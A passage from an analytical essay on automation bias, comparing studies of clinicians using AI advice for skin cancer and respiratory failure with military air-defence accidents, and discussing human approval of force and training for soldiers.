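The researchers simulated this procedure with answers from earlier experiments, pairing people who had judged the same case without AI. On average, the procedure was 4.45 points more accurate than giving one person advice. It was more accurate in all ten datasets, though by only 0.2 points in one.

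Two of the datasets concerned skin cancer. In the larger, with 109 clinicians and 196 images, the advantage was 3.3 points (interval 1.0 to 5.7). In the smaller, it was 4.7 points, but the interval ran from −3.3 to 12.1. The smaller dataset had only 24 images, and Berger and colleagues could use only 20 of the 37 dermatologists recruited, because the others had not been told that their advice came from an AI.

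The procedure did better because the second person sided with the AI more often than people who received its advice did. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the second person answered correctly in 71% of cases, while 34% of people who received correct advice adopted it. But when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person answered correctly in only 47% of cases, while 80% of people who received wrong advice kept their correct answer.

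Independent judgement therefore did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. The procedure was 11.9 points less accurate than advice when the AI was wrong, and 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right. If those differences held, the procedure would be more accurate overall only with an AI that was right more than about 53% of the time, so it would be a poor defence against a faulty or sabotaged system.

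The value of having a second person break ties between the first person and the AI also depends on who the second person is. On a yes-or-no question, with an AI that is right 80% of the time and independent errors, two of the hypothetical experts would gain 9.6 percentage points in accuracy, compared with 4 for one expert who gets AI advice. Two novices would gain 15 points, compared with 20 for one novice who gets advice. If an expert broke ties for a novice, accuracy would rise 30 points above the novice's own, to 80%. The expert could reach 80% alone, but would need to look at only half the cases when breaking ties.

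The data show a similar pattern. People with low unaided accuracy scored 17 points higher than with AI advice when a second person with high accuracy broke the tie, but one point lower when the second person also had low accuracy. But in the larger skin cancer dataset, with second people of all levels, the best third of clinicians gained 8.4 points over AI advice, while the weakest third gained nothing. Luck may explain some of this difference, because each clinician judged only about 14 images and the researchers ranked clinicians by the same unaided answers they then used in the simulation.

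The procedure needs a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, and in about a third of the skin cancer cases. It also misses any mistake that the first person and the AI share. An earlier paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), shows that correlated errors reduce the benefit of combining judgements. In all six of that paper's datasets, including two on skin cancer, the procedure was more accurate than a majority vote of three people but less accurate than the AI alone. Part of the reason to use it is therefore to have a person approve each decision.

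One advantage is that users can adjust the procedure to how harmful each kind of mistake is. If they set the AI to call every lesion malignant, a lesion is cleared only when both people judge it benign. This finds more cancers but causes more false alarms.

All these results come from recombining existing answers. In a clinic, a second person would probably know that the first person and the AI had disagreed, and might judge the case differently. An experiment on withholding advice shows that just knowing what an AI has done can change people's decisions.

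### Withholding advice that is likely to be wrong

An AI could also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. In the formula, this would remove the new errors if people who receive no advice decide as they would have without an AI.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 American hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. For each patient, they decided separately whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. They judged three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned them to see either all the AI's predictions or only those less likely to be wrong, with the rest replaced by a message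 that the model was deferring to them.

The results below cover only the predictions that the researchers had chosen for withholding, about nine in ten of which were wrong.

| | Without AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions almost eliminated the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed about as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions, and more than they had without AI. Withholding was therefore better than showing bad advice, but not the same as having no AI. Jabbour and colleagues note that missing a treatment may be the more harmful mistake for these patients.

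When the AI showed no prediction for a disease, the clinicians may have assumed the patient did not have it, although they had to confirm beforehand that a missing prediction did not mean this. They may also have concentrated on the diseases that still had predictions. The second explanation would not apply to an AI that gives a single piece of advice per case, so missed treatments might not increase with a friend-or-enemy label or a melanoma score.

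Withholding seemed to help more when clinicians had shorter medical training or had used decision support tools before. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training, and by 10 points among physicians. Withholding recovered 13 of those points for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and two for physicians. Clinicians who had used decision support tools before recovered all nine points they had lost, while those new to the tools recovered three of 12. These comparisons were exploratory, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so their experience with AI may not explain their larger recovery.

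The overall improvement is uncertain too. The researchers compared each version of the AI with the clinicians' unaided decisions, but did not report a test of the five-point difference between showing and withholding predictions. The unaided cases always came first, so fatigue could have contributed to the later mistakes.

The most important limitation is that the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which advice to withhold. A real system would have to use its own uncertainty, so it would sometimes withhold correct advice and show wrong advice. Withholding correct advice would leave some errors uncorrected, which would be an especially serious problem for novices.

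*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) examined a system that did use the AI's own uncertainty. Members of the public judged whether statements were true or false with help from GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. When the AI was confident, people were less accurate than it was, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. The best arrangement let the AI decide these cases alone and left the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's estimate for the uncertain cases barely improved accuracy. In an August 2026 revision, the researchers estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best arrangement would leave far fewer cases to people and be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

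The participants were not experts, and specialists might contribute more. The arrangement also works only if the AI's confidence reliably indicates its accuracy. In the 2020 skin cancer study, the falsified diagnoses had the same high confidence percentages as correct ones. A system that withheld only uncertain advice would have shown them to the clinician, and one that decided high-confidence cases without a clinician would have accepted them.

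## How far the findings on clinicians apply to soldiers

Without an experiment on soldiers with different amounts of training, any claim about how they would respond to false identifications rests partly on the findings about clinicians. More skilled clinicians usually gained less from good advice and seemed to resist bad advice better. How far this applies to soldiers depends on how closely identifying a target resembles diagnosing a lesion. Two accidents are useful for making that comparison because official investigators reconstructed what the equipment displayed and what the crews did.

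### Two air defence accidents

In the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot missile units shot down two friendly aircraft. On 22 March, a crew in Kuwait was watching for ballistic missiles when its display showed a radar-seeking missile flying straight at it. It was actually a British Tornado descending towards its base. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer's criteria for such missiles were so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The Tornado's transponder also failed to reply, probably because it had lost power. The crew followed its rules and fired. In April a Patriot missile destroyed an American F/A-18, but this case involved more than a crew approving a wrong label. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that radar interference had created a false ballistic missile track. An officer ordered the launchers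 to "ready" as a preparation, but had forgotten or never known that the system was in automatic mode and would then fire by itself. The interceptor found no missile and homed in on the jet.

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf with some 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that the Iranian military also used. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the ship's recorded data showed a steady climb and a civilian transponder code throughout. Operators nevertheless told the captain that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter, descending and gaining speed. The investigators thought that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on data from the ship's combat system, Aegis.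 Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that this remained a matter for human judgment. Kahn and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. An operator had also left an identification reader aimed at the airport, where it probably picked up a military code from an aircraft on the ground, and the operator attached that code to the airliner.

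Official accounts differ on why the crew thought the airliner was descending. The 1988 investigators suggested that operators under stress had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* instead attributes the error to a mix-up of track numbers. The computer had moved the airliner to a new track number and given its old one, 4474, to a US Navy jet. When the captain asked about 4474, the answer he got described the jet. The 1988 timeline offers some support for this. About two minutes before the launch, an operator briefly called up 4474, which was then 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it was about 385. If this explanation is right, the computer's reassignment of the number helped to mislead the crew, and the accident is a poor example of people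 rejecting good advice. But the captain's adviser on air threats had a display that showed the airliner climbing, and did not check it.

### How the two tasks differ

The table compares the two tasks and gives the likely effect of each difference on how often people follow a wrong identification.

| Condition | Skin lesion | Possible target | Likely effect on following wrong advice | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
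| Time | Usually enough for a second look | A minute or less in some air defence, much longer for planned strikes | More, when time is short | Mostly inference |
| Image | Close, lit and magnified | Often distant, dark or only a radar track | More | Experiments with soldiers and civilians |
| Categories | Seven in many tests | Two or three | More, because a wrong label is rarely absurd | Inference |
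| Share of true targets | 95 melanomas among 603 lesions in one biopsy study | Nine missiles among 41,000 friendly flights in 2003 | Probably more | Mostly inference |
| Learning the truth | Often, from a biopsy | Late or never | Either way, since habits go uncorrected | An experiment with physicians |
| Deception | None | Expected | Either way | Inference |
| Other people checking | Often a colleague or pathologist | Sometimes nobody | More, if the crew is alone or colleagues repeat one another | Accident investigations |
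| Undoing the error | Often possible | Rarely possible after firing | Depends on which error people fear | Weak evidence from a simulation |

The evidence is strongest for image quality. The soldiers in Kogler's study relied mostly on their identification aid when dark goggles hid the camouflage. Radar is an extreme case, because the operators on the Vincennes could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Unlike a dermatologist, who can look at the lesion again, a crew that doubts a label may have nothing else to check.

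Time is harder to assess. Sources disagree even about how long the crew had to decide in the Tornado case. The British board of inquiry said about a minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different parts of the engagement. Greitzer and Andrews (2008), in *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification*, review research in which people under stress concentrate on their main task, ignore other cues and decide on incomplete information. Time pressure should therefore make people rely more on whatever is most prominent, which may be the machine's label or, as on the Vincennes, a colleague shouting.

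Wrong labels are also more believable when there are only two or three categories. Some wrong diagnoses are plainly absurd, but "enemy" is seldom an absurd label in a war. A third category, "unknown", could give a crew a reason to wait. It did not on the Vincennes, because the system listed the unidentified airliner as "unknown, assumed enemy". Crowe thought the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label. An "unknown" label also failed to prevent a mistake in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the ship's screens showed US jets as "unknown", and the crew took them for cruise missiles.

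When true targets are rare, even a very accurate machine's alarms are unreliable. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine Patriot engagements of ballistic missiles during some 41,000 coalition flights. Patriot units also shot down two aircraft, about one in every 20,000 flights but 18% of the 11 American Patriot engagements. These figures exclude alarms on which nobody fired. A crew that knew this would have good reason to doubt an alarm, but most crews will never see a false one, so they have little chance to learn caution from experience. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varies.

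Soldiers may also learn late, or never, whether they identified a target correctly, and even the physicians who got feedback after every image adjusted only slightly to the AI's accuracy. Some 25 minutes after the missiles hit, the crew of the Vincennes reported shooting down an F-14. More than nine hours after the attack, the crew still reported that the aircraft had been a descending F-14, although its headquarters had by then learned that an airliner was overdue. If no airliner had been missing, the crew might have gone on believing that its identification was right.

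Deception can make people trust a machine too much or too little. An enemy who imitates a friendly signal creates a false label that appears certain, much like the falsified percentages in the 2020 skin cancer study. But the possibility of deception also makes true information less convincing. Crowe argued that the airliner's civilian code proved little, because an attacker could use one as camouflage. Iranian fighters had transmitted no code during a battle that April.

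Another person's check is useful only if that person looks independently and speaks up. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no direct link to their headquarters because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. But the other accidents happened even though more people were involved. A Washington Post story in the AI Incident Database reports that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for a missile. Near the Vincennes, the captain of USS Sides correctly judged Flight 655 to be an airliner but did not say so because he assumed that the Vincennes had a better radar picture. According to Janes, the US Navy partly blamed the Gettysburg accident on a lack of "forceful backup" on the ship.

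Whether people accept a wrong label may also depend on which irreversible error they fear more. A clinician can remove a mole to be safe, and if it was harmless, the patient is left with a scar. A crew has no comparably safe choice, because firing may destroy an airliner and holding fire against a real missile may get the crew killed. In the drone simulation by Holbrook and colleagues, where nobody was under attack, participants changed their minds less readily after identifying civilian allies than after identifying enemies. Crews defending themselves could easily show the opposite tendency.

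Most of these differences suggest that soldiers will follow wrong advice more often than clinicians do, but working conditions vary greatly within the armed forces. An analyst with a day to study drone footage is in a situation closer to a dermatologist's than to a Patriot crew's.

### Predictions for soldiers with different training

The middle column below contains predictions from the clinical studies, not findings about soldiers.

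| | Prediction | Military evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit | Gains most from correct labels and gives up the largest share of right answers to wrong ones | Civilians who were poor at recognising aircraft switched more often. Nobody has compared recruits' gains with those of other soldiers |
| Trained observer, practised at recognising particular aircraft or vehicles | Gains less, and keeps more right answers when the target is clearly visible | The West Point cadets fit this, but they differed from the civilians in many ways besides skill |
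| Experienced crew | Gains least, and rejects many wrong labels but not those that look certain or that it cannot check | Trained crews have followed wrong classifications in combat. No experiment has compared them with novices |

Contrary to the simplest version of this pattern, skill at the task was not enough to protect people from misleading advice in the military studies. The students in the drone simulation were about as accurate as the cadets but far easier to mislead, perhaps because the students could not look at the target again. Military personnel also do not always trust machines too much; for example, the Israeli personnel distrusted a simulated targeting system.

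Experience with the machine also differs from experience of the task. The experts in the 2020 study had learned to recognise lesions long before they saw the AI's percentages, while Patriot crews gained their experience on the automated system itself. The crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but the British board of inquiry found that Patriot training taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, not to spot false alarms. Operational tests had already shown that the system could misclassify aircraft, but Hawley found that the crews' training never covered this. They practised fixed drills, did them well and concluded that they were ready for combat. This kind of practice could make crews more vulnerable to the system's errors as they gain experience, which is the opposite of what the clinical studies predict. No skin cancer study has tested clinicians who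 had spent years learning to defer to an AI.

What soldiers learn first may also matter. In the research that Greitzer and Andrews review, well-practised skills suffer less under stress, but people under stress also tend to return to the habits they learned first. If a recruit learns to trust the display and only later hears about automation bias, the warning may fail when it is most needed. This is an inference, because none of this research tested warnings about automation bias. Greitzer and Andrews suggest that soldiers first learn under little stress, then practise under gradually more realistic pressure.

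### Whether human approval catches machine errors

Many governments want a person to approve the use of force, partly because that person may notice when the machine is wrong. The best argument for this safeguard is that people can use information the machine lacks. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recalls the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false. Likewise, a Patriot operator who knows that friendly jets are returning to base can doubt the computer's label even when an aircraft fits its criteria perfectly.

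People can also wait before firing. If the crew had delayed, the Patriot system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The captain of the Vincennes held fire when the airliner came within 20 miles because the ship had detected no signals from a fighter's radar. The Defense Science Board concluded from the Patriot accidents that operators needed more control. Supporters of human judgment can also accept that it is fallible. Ramos (2026) argues for it in *We Shot the Wrong People* while recalling a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan.

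These examples show that people can catch a machine's errors, but not that they usually will. Petrov is famous partly because what he did was unusual, and the captain of the Vincennes fired in the end. A person who has no independent information, or no time to use it, can do little more than delay the decision.

Hawley, who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, makes the strongest case against relying on human approval. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. US policy requires "positive human control", but in his experience officials have considered this requirement met by little more than "a warm body" at the controls. The F/A-18 accident shows how attempted oversight can fail. After the Tornado accident, commanders had kept the launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before the system fired, but the order to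 make the launchers ready had the effect of an order to fire.

Faster targeting could further weaken human approval. Kahn and colleagues write that an American unit using the Maven Smart System, which helps to find and select targets, needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had over 2,000 support staff during the 2003 Iraq war. Unless the software also makes checking much easier, each target will get less human attention. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

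But approval may not always be a formality. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that suggested people as targets, were probably wrong to say that operators had only seconds to decide. In their view, its use reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. If so, commanders made an important decision before operators approved any individual target.

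The experiments allow a rough estimate of how human approval changes the results. If people were as accurate on the machine's mistakes as on other cases, the West Point cadets would have rejected about 69 of 100 wrong identifications and the drone simulation students about 34. The cadets would also have rejected about 12 of 100 correct identifications, and the students about 8. The figures for wrong identifications are probably too high, because machines' natural errors tend to fall on hard cases and both groups gave their own answer before they saw the advice. Still, neither side of the dispute is right about all users, since approval can stop most errors or only a minority, depending on who approves and whether they can check the identification.

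If the American Patriot crews had matched the cadets' rates in their 11 engagements of 2003, they would have avoided one or two of the shots at friendly aircraft, but they would also have let about one of the nine ballistic missiles through. Whether that would have been a better result overall depends on where the missile would have landed.

This trade-off is the basis for a third view, that operators should defer more to better machines. If a machine is right much more often than its operator, overruling it will usually be a mistake. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The Vincennes case also offers some support, since the ship's system data were more accurate than the crew's reports.

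Accurate machines encourage automation bias, but making a machine more accurate can still reduce the number of right answers lost to its errors. Suppose a machine's errors fall from ten per 100 cases to two, while the share of right answers that people abandon because of those errors rises from 20% to 60%. If people alone would be right on 80% of the cases the machine gets wrong, the number of right answers lost still falls, from 1.6 to about 1 per 100 cases.

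The argument for more deference is weakened because a system that is accurate in one setting may not be accurate in another. The Defense Science Board thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but not a war with thousands of friendly flights for every hostile missile. An enemy may also discover how to cause the same error repeatedly, and a crew that has learned to defer will then have little defence. More deference is therefore easiest to justify for fast missiles that few friendly aircraft resemble, and hardest for aircraft and people. Even the case for missiles has limits, since a false missile track led to the loss of the F/A-18.

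### What states have said about training

States have recognised automation bias as a problem, though mostly in general terms. Kahn and colleagues quote two international texts. The first is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. Under it, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limits, partly to reduce the risk of automation bias. The second, a provisional text from May 2025 by a United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons, calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

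The declaration covers people who only approve the use of AI, which is useful because a senior officer may never have operated the system. But the passages that Kahn and colleagues quote do not specify how often a trained person should be able to reject a wrong identification. States are also still working out which methods best reduce automation bias. A country could therefore meet the commitment with a lecture, without anyone knowing whether the lecture had changed what soldiers do.

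The history of Patriot shows why soldiers' performance matters more than whether they completed their training. In 2005 and 2006, Hawley and colleagues watched a unit prepare for a test of improved Patriot software. The unit completed its training events but missed its performance goals, and simulated attacks on friendly aircraft were still far too common in the test. By 2017 the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and was teaching operators to question the system's classifications, but it had not made the training substantially longer.

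In 1988, the Vincennes investigators proposed a more demanding kind of live missile exercise, in which some target drones would fly like airliners and transmit civilian codes, close to simulated enemies. The Defense Science Board later recommended that Patriot training include confusing situations and surprises. After the Gettysburg accident, the admiral who oversaw the investigation advised sending the findings to dozens of Navy units so that they could change their practices, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Exercises with planted false identifications would go further, because they would work much like the skin cancer experiment with falsified advice. If the armed forces recorded each crew's first judgment and final decision, they could also find out whether recruits, trained observers and experienced crews differ.
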